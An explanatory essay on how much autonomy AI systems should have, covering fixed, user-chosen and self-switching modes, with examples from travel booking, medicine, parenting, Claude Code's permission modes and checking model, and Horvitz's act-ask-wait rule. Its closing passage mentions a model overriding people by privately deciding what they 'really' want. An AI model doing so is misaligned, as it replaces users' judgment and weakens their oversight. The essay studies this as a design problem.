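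In one of Dai and Singh's examples, the specialist identifies 77% of ill patients and clears 95% of healthy ones, while the AI identifies 97% but clears only 62%. For a patient with a 33% chance of disease, the fraction is above 1, so the specialist's "no" always stands. For a patient with an 80% chance, it stands only about 41% of the time. A missed diagnosis costs 150 units and an unnecessary treatment 50. The model's formulas then give these expected costs per patient:

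| Chance of disease | No AI | AI as gatekeeper | AI as second opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.70 | **4.65** | 5.52 |
| 33% | **13.06** | 13.16 | 13.48 |
| 60% | 21.70 | 23.16 | **11.48** |

The gatekeeper is best for the first patient because it screens out healthy people whom the specialist might have treated by mistake. The second opinion is best for the third because it catches disease that the specialist missed. The clinic does best without AI between about 31% and 35%, which is surprising because these patients' conditions are quite uncertain. But at 33% the advantage over the gatekeeper is less than 1%, and this range exists only for some combinations of costs and accuracy. Dai and Singh find that some use of AI is always best when the two kinds of error cost about the same.

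Afroogh and colleagues treat this as support for assigning roles by risk, but "risk" has different meanings in the two papers. In the medical model, it is the probability of disease. A patient with a 1% chance of a deadly cancer is low-risk in that model but high-risk in the task-driven framework, where risk depends on the harm an error would cause.

They also report that a second opinion cuts missed diagnoses by about 38–68%. In the original paper, this range is the reduction in the total expected cost of missed diagnoses and false alarms combined, when the specialist misses many cases and a missed diagnosis is especially costly. No doctor used the AI on a patient; the figures come from a simulation using records of 210 patients, 47 of them with glaucoma, and assumed accuracy rates for the specialist and the AI.

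### Certificates and operating conditions

Choosing a mode in advance achieves little if the product doesn't keep to it. For this purpose, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that specify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer gives an outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", the evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body runs private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or a better case.

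Suppose the traveller's assistant has a certificate for level 4, where the traveller acts as an approver. The certificate sets only the maximum level, so the assistant could still consult her about her preferences before searching, as a level 3 agent would. It could not become a level 5 agent that buys tickets while she observes.

A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate, so the developer has to renew it, perhaps through a faster process if the change is minor. Repeated renewal could be hard to sustain for products that get a new model or tool every few weeks, since even one new tool can change when an agent asks for approval.

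Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, likewise tell organisations to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or context change. They borrow the five user roles and class every level 5 agent as high risk. But they also score agents on twelve dimensions, such as whether their actions can be reversed, and a top score on any one makes an agent high risk. The traveller's assistant would be high risk even if it asked before every purchase, because it acts in other companies' systems. This scoring partly answers the worry that a single click of approval may not make an agent much safer.

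In driving automation, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, which can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A manufacturer might offer a car that drives itself only on motorways, in dry weather and below 60 km/h. Testers can then concentrate on those conditions, and the manufacturer makes no promise about how the system will perform in others.

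SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, also covers what happens when a car is about to leave the conditions it was designed to drive in. At level 3, the car alerts the driver to take over. At level 4, if nobody takes over, the car has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over.

A travel assistant could have a domain too, such as domestic flights on refundable fares under $500. It can easily check those conditions on a booking page. A condition like "when the user is too busy to answer" is just as easy to write down but much harder to detect.

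### What European law requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but probably not a flight-booking assistant. Before a system goes on the market, the provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

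As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it safely.

Most of this rules out some modes without choosing one. Sheridan and Verplank's level 10, where the computer ignores the person, would be hard to reconcile with the law. An employer could presumably comply by using software that either drafts decisions for approval or acts under supervision. The overseer must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override it, so the law guarantees the person some power to change the mode.

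The Article comes close to prescribing a mode for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. It cites delays in technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. Systems already on the market by the relevant start date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

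It is also unsettled how anyone will show that they comply with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether a tired recruiter would press it in time takes an experiment. The argument that fixed modes are easy to certify is therefore stronger for the machine's role than for the person's.

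### When a fixed rule becomes a rule for switching

The main objection to fixing a mode is that circumstances vary within a single task. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that autonomy is not a "static attribute" and that a system may move between full human control and full AI autonomy as conditions change. Dai and Singh's model supports this objection as much as it supports matching, because the best arrangement for diagnosing glaucoma differs from patient to patient even when the task, the specialist and the AI stay the same.

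Advocates can reply that a fixed rule can include conditions. For example, Dai and Singh's Pathfinder system estimates each patient's chance of glaucoma from their age, gender and a few facts about their eyes, then assigns the arrangement with the lowest expected cost. Each patient keeps the same arrangement throughout, testers can check the rule against old records, and the specialist can know which arrangement applies. A rule that the travel assistant may book refundable tickets but must ask about all others has the same advantages.

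The reply is weaker when the condition can change during the work. ServiceNow's virtual agent, one of Wulf and colleagues' cases, answers requests by itself but passes the conversation to a person if its confidence in its interpretation falls below a threshold, typically around 60%. In their example, a technician enters error codes without trouble, then describes "a loud grinding noise", and the system hands the conversation over to an expert.

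Wulf and colleagues count this as one mode, human-in-the-loop, and the arrangement stays the same over a month of requests. Within the technician's conversation, though, the virtual agent handed the work to a person because it detected a low score. The low score is therefore a trigger, and the virtual agent is an adaptive system, as is a car that tells its driver to take over when it starts to rain. In both cases the designer has fixed the rule for switching, but the mode changes during use.

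Some of the case for fixing things in advance still applies here. A company can test a 60% threshold before release and take responsibility for choosing it, which would be harder with software that kept revising its own rule. But users can no longer assume that they are always in the same mode, and the rule works only as well as the signal it depends on. ServiceNow's score measures whether the software has understood the request, not whether its answer is right or how serious a wrong answer would be. The handover also requires a human agent to be available.

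A designer can add conditions for such cases, but each one is another thing to detect and test, and designers can add only the conditions they think of. The travel assistant's rule might cover fares, deadlines and meetings but not a traveller who would rather see a friend in Denver tonight.

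## The case for leaving the choice to the person

In an adaptable system, the user sets the mode. The case for this is that she knows things the system can't detect, has to live with the result, and knows which mode is in use because she picked it. For example, a traveller who would rather see a friend in Denver can tell the assistant not to book anything, even if its designer didn't anticipate that.

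Some of what the traveller knows is unrecorded, like the friend, and some of it doesn't exist yet when the task begins. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *DuetUI*, asked 12 people to design their ideal software for planning a trip and for moving to a new city, with a chatbot and a prototyping tool to help. All 12 expressed their goals in stages, starting with a basic aim and revising it after seeing what came back. One remarked that "after I see something, I might have different ideas." If the traveller learns that the only seat left tonight involves a long wait in Chicago, a night in Denver may start to appeal to her. Even an assistant that had read every message she ever wrote might not have predicted this, which is a reason to let her change the mode midway as well as at the start.

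She also pays for the ticket. If she is responsible for the outcome and controls how much the assistant may do, she is not in the position of the office clerk, who has to answer for a flight that the software picked. This argument is weaker when someone other than the user bears the consequences. A doctor who lets an AI system work unsupervised is mostly risking the patient's health.

Choosing the mode also helps a person stay aware of it. A traveller who has switched the assistant to "book without asking" knows that if it goes quiet, it may have booked something. If the assistant made the switch itself, it would have to tell her, and she would have to notice. But having a choice doesn't guarantee understanding. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators used an automated system no more accurately when they could choose how much it disclosed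 about its workings than when that setting was fixed.

### Delegating as to a subordinate

A short menu of modes gives a person only a crude way to use what she knows. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed that people direct automation the way a manager directs a capable subordinate, giving as much or as little detail as the job calls for.

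Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, explains delegation using the example of a business trip. A manager can say "Get me to LAX on Monday", or can specify the booking site, a nonstop flight, a car and a hotel. The shorter instruction leaves more decisions to the subordinate. A subordinate also has more autonomy if fewer of those decisions need approval, or if they control more resources. For instance, one subordinate might be able to spend $5,000 of the company's credit, while another has to ask about anything over $100.

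Miller distinguishes seven levels of authority, from full authority, at which the subordinate acts and need not report, down to none. Most resemble levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but Miller adds one at which the subordinate only watches the supervisor work and offers criticism. The supervisor can also set a different level for each part of a job. A drone sent to photograph a target might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight there, and only recommend how to take the picture.

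Seven levels for each of three subtasks give 343 combinations, so a usable system needs defaults. Miller would let policy set some of them. If military rules require a person to approve every weapons release, no operator can delegate that approval to the system. An adaptable system can therefore contain limits that someone other than the operator fixed in advance.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, also lists five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can give and combine:

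| Kind of instruction | What the traveller might say |
| --- | --- |
| A goal | "Get me to Boston tonight" |
| A plan | "Check the nonstops, then the connections, then book the cheapest" |
| Something to avoid | "Don't route me through Chicago" |
| Something to include | "Use my airline credit" |
| A policy, which ranks outcomes | "I'd pay $100 more to arrive before midnight" |

The subordinate has to respond to the first four by doing as instructed or reporting that it can't. A policy is for circumstances that nobody can list beforehand, so the subordinate has to work out which available option is best by the supervisor's standards.

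The prototype interface is modeled on a sports team's playbook, in which the name of a play stands for a sequence of moves the players already know. An operator planning a mission for unmanned combat aircraft might pick the play "Airfield Denial", then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planning software, or go on to specify formations, altitudes and individual aircraft. As few as five selections can produce a complete plan. The software reports a problem if the operator asks for something impossible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range. The prototype accepts plans and things to include, but not the other kinds of instruction. Miller's group developed policies in separate software, one version of which divided up battlefield communications bandwidth.

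A chatbot accepts all five kinds in ordinary language, which would once have taken years of engineering, but it usually lacks the shared list of plays. A trained pilot and a commander both know which tasks "airfield denial" includes, whereas "sort out my flight" could mean finding a seat, holding it or buying it.

Miller and Parasuraman credit flexible delegation with better situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening in a task and what is likely to happen next), more accurate use of automation, a more balanced workload and greater acceptance by users. But awareness and a lighter workload can conflict. Miller (2014) points out in *Delegation and transparency* that automation can't save a person any work if she has to keep track of everything it does. Miller's solution is to let her instructions determine what the automation reports to her. If she asked for a nonstop flight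 under $500, she needs to know that the cheapest one costs $520, but she doesn't need a list of the connecting flights the assistant ignored.

### Modes that users can select today

Coding agents have the most developed menus of modes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the main ones in Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Little beyond reading; it asks before most edits, commands and network access |
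| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder and runs common file commands there |
| Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan, but leaves the source code alone until the user approves |
| Auto | Most actions, while a second AI model checks them and blocks risky ones |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, without that check |

The user can press Shift+Tab to move between modes during a session, and a status bar shows the current one. Some modes appear only if the user has enabled them. As of March 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had similar modes. In its "Auto" preset, it edited files and ran commands in the working folder by itself, but asked before editing files elsewhere or using the network. A user who only wanted to talk or plan could switch it to read-only.

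Plan mode comes closest to Miller and Parasuraman's idea, because it ties the choice of mode to a particular piece of work. When users approve Claude's plan, they also choose whether Claude should carry it out in auto mode or check each edit with them. Users can also write rules that allow or block specific tools, and the blocking rules apply in every mode.

Showing a mode's name in a status bar doesn't fully solve mode confusion. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete files and directories in the project folder without asking. A user could choose this mode deliberately, see its name on the screen and still be wrong about what it allows.

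A menu doesn't give the user the whole choice either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company began starting new sessions on several of its plans in auto mode on 14 August 2026. Previously, the agent had asked about each action. Users who had already set a default kept it, although some got a one-time question about switching. Everyone else works in the mode Anthropic picked unless they change it, and an organisation's administrators can remove auto mode altogether. Claude Code also automatically goes back to asking the user for approval if the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress.

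### Parents who chose as they talked

A difficult conversation between a parent and child is a hard test for the idea that people should choose how much an AI does, because the parent, unlike a programmer using an agent, can't pause to decide. *Adapting AI to the Moment* began with eight parents of children aged six to eight. Each recorded a ten-minute talk with their child about an everyday difficulty, such as a quarrel with a friend, then reviewed the recording with two researchers and marked where AI could have helped.

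The researchers drew six functions from these sessions. The AI could introduce a topic through a story or example, suggest words for the parent to say, give the parent feedback, summarise the conversation, speak directly to the child, or produce pictures. Some parents wanted to combine these entirely by hand, and one said, "The freer, the better". Others preferred ready-made combinations so that they wouldn't have to keep switching. Most wanted the software to suggest a combination and leave the decision to them. The parents consistently wanted the final say, whichever approach they preferred.

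The researchers then built COMPASS, an application that lets a parent turn each of the six functions on or off with one tap. They count each of the 64 possible combinations as a collaboration mode. Before the conversation, parents could describe what they needed and have the software propose a starting set. During the conversation, only the parent changed the mode. These modes are finer-grained than most in the frameworks, because many differ only in the kind of help the parent gets. The division of work changes most clearly when the AI speaks to the child.

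Twenty-one Chinese parent–child pairs, most of them including a mother, used COMPASS in a laboratory. After ten minutes of free practice, they talked about a difficult topic for about 20 minutes. Each parent then watched a replay with a researcher, rated their own state and the child's for each period between switches, and explained their choices.

Parents changed mode an average of 7.90 times per conversation, about once every two and a half minutes, and together used 41 of the 64 modes. The eight most common modes accounted for only 51% of cases, so a designer who had guessed all eight would still have missed about half of what parents chose. The choices did follow a pattern, since all eight modes included suggested wording and summaries, along with other functions.

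Their choices varied with workload, emotion and the stage of the conversation:

- **Workload.** Parents under a heavy mental load made more use of suggested wording and summaries. When their energy was low, they used pictures less.
- **Emotion.** When a parent's emotions were intense, they used fewer stories and suggested phrases, and more often had the AI summarise or speak to the child. Parents also cut back on stories and suggested phrases when the child was sad or angry. With a calm or happy child, they used more stories, pictures and feedback.
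- **Stage.** While working out what the problem was, parents relied more on summaries and let the AI speak less. They wanted more suggested wording while exploring the problem, and less once the child was expressing emotions or the two of them were looking for a solution.

Some of these results may be due to chance, because the study tested at least 90 correlations between 15 features of the situation and six functions, and several of the reported results are significant only at the 5% level. Parents may also have switched more often than they would after a month of use, because they were still trying things out. They used pictures more than twice as much in the second half of their sessions as in the first, and the study describes some modes as short-lived experiments.

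*Adapting AI to the Moment* nevertheless concludes that software should continuously infer the mode. If parents regularly want suggested wording at one stage and not at the next, software that recognised the stage could switch modes itself and save them a tap at a delicate moment. The interviews give this some support, since parents in the first group of eight had worried that frequent switching would disturb the conversation.

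An advocate of adaptable systems can use the same data. Parents made all of those switches, and the study had no version in which the software made them, so it can't show that automatic switching would have matched the parents' choices or that they would have accepted it. Parents rated workload and emotion afterwards, with a replay to help them, whereas software would have to estimate both live. Some reasons for switching were particular to one child. A parent noted that pictures and other media might raise a boy's interest or might distract him by getting him to talk to the AI. A correlation across 21 families is little help in predicting which would happen on a given evening.

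The case for having the software infer the mode relies on regularities in parents' choices, while the case for leaving the choice to parents relies on who made those choices and what they knew. A better test would have the software record which mode it would have picked, without acting on it, and compare that with what the parent did next. Agreement with the parent still wouldn't show that the mode was a good one, and the researchers did not measure how the children fared.

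### What workers say they want

Parents can decide how to use AI with their children, but at work the employer often decides. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked workers what they would prefer. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 1,500 people in 104 occupations, with at least ten people in each, and 844 tasks from a US Department of Labor database. Each worker first talked about their job in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they knew. Separately, 52 AI experts rated the same tasks by what AI could do at the time.

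Both groups used the five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the agent handles the task alone. At H2 it needs minimal human input to do its best work. At H3 the agent and the human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

On 46.1% of the tasks, workers' average rating favoured having AI do the whole task, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, this was true of only 17.1% of tasks. On the agency scale, H3 (equal partnership between human and AI) was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5 (continuous human involvement).

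Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. The experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including travel agents, proofreaders and computer programmers. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because a one-level difference counts as a disagreement and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

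The scale may also not have measured what workers wanted. The question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker might answer H4 because they wanted to stay involved or because they doubted the AI's ability. Among the 28% who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI in the interviews, the most common concern was lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, at 45%. If doubt explains most of the gap, it should shrink as the systems improve and workers see them succeed, but better systems will widen it if workers want the involvement for its own sake.

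The survey supports flexibility more than it supports individual choice. Shao and colleagues gave each task the level that most of its workers picked, and a designer could build those levels in without offering anyone a setting. The argument for a setting depends on differences between people who do the same task, and a majority vote hides those differences. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reads this line of research as showing that preferences vary between workers and contexts as well as tasks. It also cautions that studies of preference mostly cover what workers want AI to do, not what happens once they have to work within the authority and accountability that come with a system their employer has installed.

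### Choosing is work too

Every adaptable system requires the person to choose a mode on top of doing their original task. In the study of parents, those who knew more about AI kept reconfiguring COMPASS, while those who knew less stayed with fixed modes. The researchers suspect that the system was too demanding for the second group. If so, the parents who already knew more about AI benefited most from being able to choose.

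The effort can also exceed the benefit. On the earlier figures, letting the assistant book during the traveller's meeting instead of waiting saves her $45. But she has to change the setting before the meeting, without knowing whether an airline will cancel a flight. If one meeting in 50 coincides with a cancellation, she changes the setting 50 times to save $45, or 90 cents a change, and has to remember to change it back each time.

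People pay little attention to small decisions when there are many of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of those requests were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. At some point, 62% of users had opted out of at least some requests by using the bypass mode or clicking "don't ask again" for commands. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people will exercise control if the decision is large enough to be worth reading about.

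A person can reduce the work of choosing by setting a standing rule, but the assistant then has to judge when the rule applies.

Another option is for the system to propose a change of mode and wait for consent, as most of the eight parents had wanted. This is a form of mixed initiative in which only the person can make the change. Andrea Bunt tested an early version in software called MICA, which recommended customisations to the user's interface and showed how much time each would save. Users preferred this to customising the interface without help.

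In *Mixed-Initiative Context*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a chat system that suggests ways to organise a long conversation, such as moving a side question into a separate branch. Nothing changes until the user accepts. The study had only six participants, and they were reorganising a conversation rather than handing over authority. Two said that without a prompt they often forgot to branch or did so less, which favours proposals over a menu that people must remember to open. One welcomed suggestions while brainstorming but not once she had settled on a direction. Another warned that too many proposals would lead users to just click "accept". Approval fatigue could therefore return, with people accepting changes of mode as unthinkingly as they once accepted commands.

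Claude Code limits extra questions by proposing a mode switch within a question the user already has to answer. When it asks to run a command in manual mode, one of the answers can be "Yes, and switch to auto mode". This takes no additional time, but the offer comes when the user is likely to be most tired of being asked, and it is only ever to switch to a mode with fewer questions.

A proposal still requires the system to judge the situation, but its mistakes do less harm. If the assistant misreads the traveller's calendar and offers to take over when she has no meeting, she loses a few seconds saying no. If it makes the same mistake and takes over without asking, she may end up with a $400 ticket she didn't want. A proposal can't help once she is out of reach, so the assistant has to ask before two o'clock. If the airline cancels the flight at ten past, when her phone is off and she hasn't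 agreed to anything, the assistant must either wait or act without her consent.

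## The case for letting the system change mode

The main argument for an adaptive system, which changes the mode itself, is that the people who most need a change are often too busy to make one or unaware that they need it. When the airline cancels the Denver traveller's flight at ten past two, her phone is off, so she doesn't know about the cancellation and can't hand the rebooking to her assistant. An adaptable assistant would stay in whatever mode she had left it in until four o'clock.

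In 1988, William Rouse, who had worked on the Illinois cockpit project, argued that a computer should give a pilot more help as a task became too demanding for the pilot to do well. He thought the computer would quite likely have to start the change, because the pilot would need help as a result of being overloaded. Prinzel (2003) quotes the passage in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*.

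An overloaded person may well skip choosing a mode, even if she knows it would help, because the choice itself takes a little planning. Research on how people schedule their work gives this some support. Feigh and colleagues cite Tulga and Sheridan's finding that people do not plan ahead when they are very busy, and Moray and colleagues' finding that people under time pressure schedule tasks badly because working out the best order uses up the time it would have saved.

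A menu of modes can become what aviation researchers call clumsy automation, which reduces people's work when they have little to do and adds to it when they are busy. Prinzel gives the example of a co-pilot who has to reprogram the flight computer during the descent, when he should be scanning for other aircraft.

Some changes also have to happen faster than a person can make them. Feigh and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system that takes over flying when another aircraft is very close, because a pilot's reflexes may be too slow.

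An adaptive system can also hand work back. If automation steps in only when the demands exceed what the pilot can manage, the pilot flies by hand the rest of the time and stays in practice. Automation fixed at the level needed for the worst ten minutes of a flight would leave the pilot with little to do for the other three hours. Similarly, if an assistant books flights without asking only while the traveller is in meetings, she still chooses her own flights at other times.

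### How an adaptive system decides to change

Feigh and colleagues describe adaptive systems as running in a loop. The system turns raw information from sensors and data feeds into an assessment of the user, the task, the surroundings and its own state. A component called the adaptations manager uses this assessment to choose a change, which the automation and the interface carry out.

In their example, physiological sensors indicate that a user's workload is high. The manager compares this with the user's current tasks and determines that the most important one is at risk. The automation takes over the less important tasks and returns them once the user has finished the most important one.

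In the traveller's case, sensing means receiving the cancellation notice and reading her calendar. Assessing means working out that she needs another flight and can't answer until four. The assistant then chooses between waiting, messaging her and booking, and acts on that choice. An error at one step affects the later ones. If the calendar is out of date, the assistant can reason correctly from it and still buy a ticket without asking her, even though she left her meeting half an hour ago and could have answered.

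The signals that can set off a change fall into five classes:

| Class of trigger | Example from Feigh and colleagues | Example for the traveller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Brain-wave readings suggest that the person's workload is high | Her calendar shows that she is in a meeting |
| System | A car is going fast, so its steering becomes more sensitive | The assistant's confidence in its reading of her request drops |
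| Environment | A military aircraft detects anti-aircraft radar and starts its defences | The airline cancels her flight |
| Task or mission | A roof-design program detects which part of the job the designer is doing and adjusts its comments | She starts filling in the booking form herself, so the assistant stops searching |
| Time or place | An aircraft is ten miles from the point where it will begin its descent | The last flight to Boston leaves in an hour |

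(Feigh and colleagues also count a direct request from the person, as in an adaptable system, as an operator trigger.)

Adaptive systems often combine triggers because one is rarely enough. The cancellation notice is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the traveller can deal with the problem herself. The calendar gives some indication of that, though it is less reliable. A system can also monitor the person's performance and step in when errors increase. Prinzel repeats an objection by the psychologist Mark Scerbo that such a system would be "entirely reactive", since the person has to start failing before any help arrives. All of these triggers depend on the system reading them accurately, and it may not.

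An adaptive system also needs a trigger for changing back. Researchers have paid less attention to this trigger, although Feigh and colleagues note that autopilots have caused accidents by disengaging when pilots did not expect it. If the traveller's meeting ends while the assistant is halfway through paying for a ticket, it isn't obvious that the assistant should stop.

### Acting, asking or waiting

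Once the assistant knows that the traveller is busy, it still has to choose what to do. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for this choice and describes a Microsoft program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. It had learned to make this estimate from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It then opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing and waited.

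The choice among the three depends on expected value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, given the evidence. Acting has one value if the user wants the service and a lower one if they don't, so that

expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The same formula, with different values, applies to asking and to waiting, and the system picks the option with the highest result. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line. Acting has the steepest line because it is the best option if the user wants the service and the worst if they don't. Asking usually falls between acting and waiting. The lines cross at thresholds, so the system only has to check which thresholds p exceeds instead of redoing the calculation every time.

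Suppose the traveller's assistant has found a non-refundable ticket, and p is the probability that she wants it. A wanted booking is worth 1, and an unwanted one costs 3. Asking her costs 0.2 in time and interruption, and waiting is worth 0. Then:

- Acting is worth p − 3(1 − p), which is 4p − 3.
- Asking is worth 1 − 0.2 if she wants the ticket and −0.2 if she doesn't, which averages to p − 0.2.

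Asking is better than waiting when p is above 0.2. Booking is better than asking when 4p − 3 is greater than p − 0.2, which is true when p is above about 0.93. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.93, and book when p is higher.

| Probability that she wants it | Waiting | Asking | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | **0** | −0.10 | −2.60 |
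| 0.50 | 0 | **0.30** | −1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | **0.80** |

Asking a question always loses 0.2, and it avoids a loss of 3 whenever she would have turned the ticket down. Asking before booking is therefore worthwhile as long as 3 × (1 − p) is more than 0.2, which sets the upper threshold.

A refundable ticket changes the answer. If an unwanted booking lowers the payoff by only 0.2, for the bother of cancelling it, acting is worth 1.2p − 0.2. Asking is worth p − 0.2, which is less whenever there is any chance that she wants the ticket, so asking is never the best choice. It lowers the payoff by as much as the mistake it would prevent. Acting beats waiting once p is above one sixth, so above that point the assistant should book even if it thinks she will probably cancel.

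The thresholds also change with the person's situation, so following the rule can require the system to change mode. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a rush. The penalty for asking can change too. In the non-refundable ticket example, let p be 0.8. If the traveller is at the gate and the penalty for interrupting her is 0.2, the assistant should ask. If she is presenting to a client and the penalty is 0.8, asking is worth 0 and acting is still worth 0.2. The assistant should then switch from proposing to acting and book the ticket, even though it has learned nothing new about what she wants.

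A deadline changes the value of waiting. If the last seat will soon be gone, waiting when she wants the flight might be worth −1 instead of 0. The assistant should then ask whenever p is above 0.1, but the threshold for booking without asking stays at 0.93 as long as she can answer. The deadline lowers the booking threshold only if she is out of reach, from 0.75 to 0.6.

All of this assumes that the traveller answers correctly. Suppose she has approval fatigue and says yes to half of the tickets she doesn't want. Asking is then worth p − 0.2 − 1.5(1 − p), and it is the best choice only when p is between 0.68 and about 0.87. At p = 0.5, the assistant should ask an attentive traveller, but it does better to wait with this one. So careless approvals don't justify acting more freely in every case, and when the traveller probably doesn't want the ticket, they are a reason for the assistant to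 wait instead of asking.

LookOut had default values for these numbers, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. This gave them some control over an adaptive system without having to choose a mode each time. LookOut could also run in a manual mode that showed a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. A cautious user could watch the check marks for a few weeks before letting it act.

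Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the system is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing a time. The travel assistant could likewise fill in the booking form and stop before payment. This fourth option does little harm if the user doesn't want it, and it would often be better than the other three.

LookOut was a low-stakes test of the rule, since its worst mistake was to open a calendar that nobody wanted. Horvitz reports how long users read a message before they were ready for help, but does not compare how well they did with and without LookOut. The rule also assumes that the traveller either has a goal or does not, when she might not have decided whether she wants to go home tonight.

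### Learning to defer

The rule for acting or asking suits decisions that belong to the user. Other questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a claim is valid, have a right answer, and either the person or the machine might be more likely to find it. Learning to defer is a method for training a model both to answer such questions and to recognise which ones to hand to a person.

ServiceNow's virtual agent hands over when its confidence falls below about 60%. That threshold takes no account of the person on the other side. Low confidence is a poor reason to hand over a case that the person would find even harder, and high confidence is a poor reason to keep one that the person would almost certainly get right. A model that has learned to defer compares the two. If m is the probability that the model's best answer is right, h is the probability that the person's answer would be right,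 and c is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error, the model defers when

h − c > m

Suppose an airline uses a model to decide claims for compensation, with a clerk available at a cost of 0.05. Take four claims, with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Model right | Clerk right | 60% confidence threshold | Learning to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine delay | 98% | 95% | Model | Model |
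| Blurred doctor's note | 55% | 85% | Clerk | Clerk |
| Obscure rule on connecting flights | 55% | 40% | Clerk | Model |
| Complaint with a long history | 80% | 95% | Model | Clerk |

On average, the clerk alone would get 79% of these claims right and the model alone 72%. With the confidence threshold, the clerk and model together get 76%, which is worse than leaving everything to the clerk. With the deferral rule, they get 83%. Both rules send two of the four claims to the clerk, so the difference comes entirely from which claims they send.

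*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* makes the general argument that if each partner is better at some parts of a task, assigning each part to the stronger partner lets both specialise and raises average performance. Training can take advantage of this specialisation. For example, a model that will hand over every blurred document doesn't need to get good at reading them, so its training can focus on the cases it keeps.

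The difficulty is estimating h. The airline needs past claims for which it has both the clerk's decision and the correct answer, and for many kinds of work nobody establishes the correct answer. The estimate can also become outdated. A clerk who averaged 85% may do worse on the fortieth blurred note of the afternoon, and an experienced clerk may leave. Deferral itself also changes the clerk's job from a mixture of claims to mostly hard ones.

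For the traveller's own flight, the deferral rule reduces to the earlier rule. She knows best what she wants, so h is close to 1, and the assistant should ask when the chance that its pick is wrong exceeds c. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking and 3 for a mistake, c is 0.2/3, or about 0.07, which gives the same confidence threshold of 0.93.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to judge

For most requests, a general-purpose assistant has no table listing how bad each possible mistake would be. The companies that train these models instead describe in ordinary language how a model should decide when to go ahead and when to check with the user.

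In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to Horvitz's reason for asking, since a question is only useful if the answer could change what the assistant does. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that agents are expected to fill in the details of incomplete instructions by themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

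The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage explaining why this is difficult. A model that sticks to the literal instructions fails in the cases nobody anticipated, where people most need its abilities, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own.

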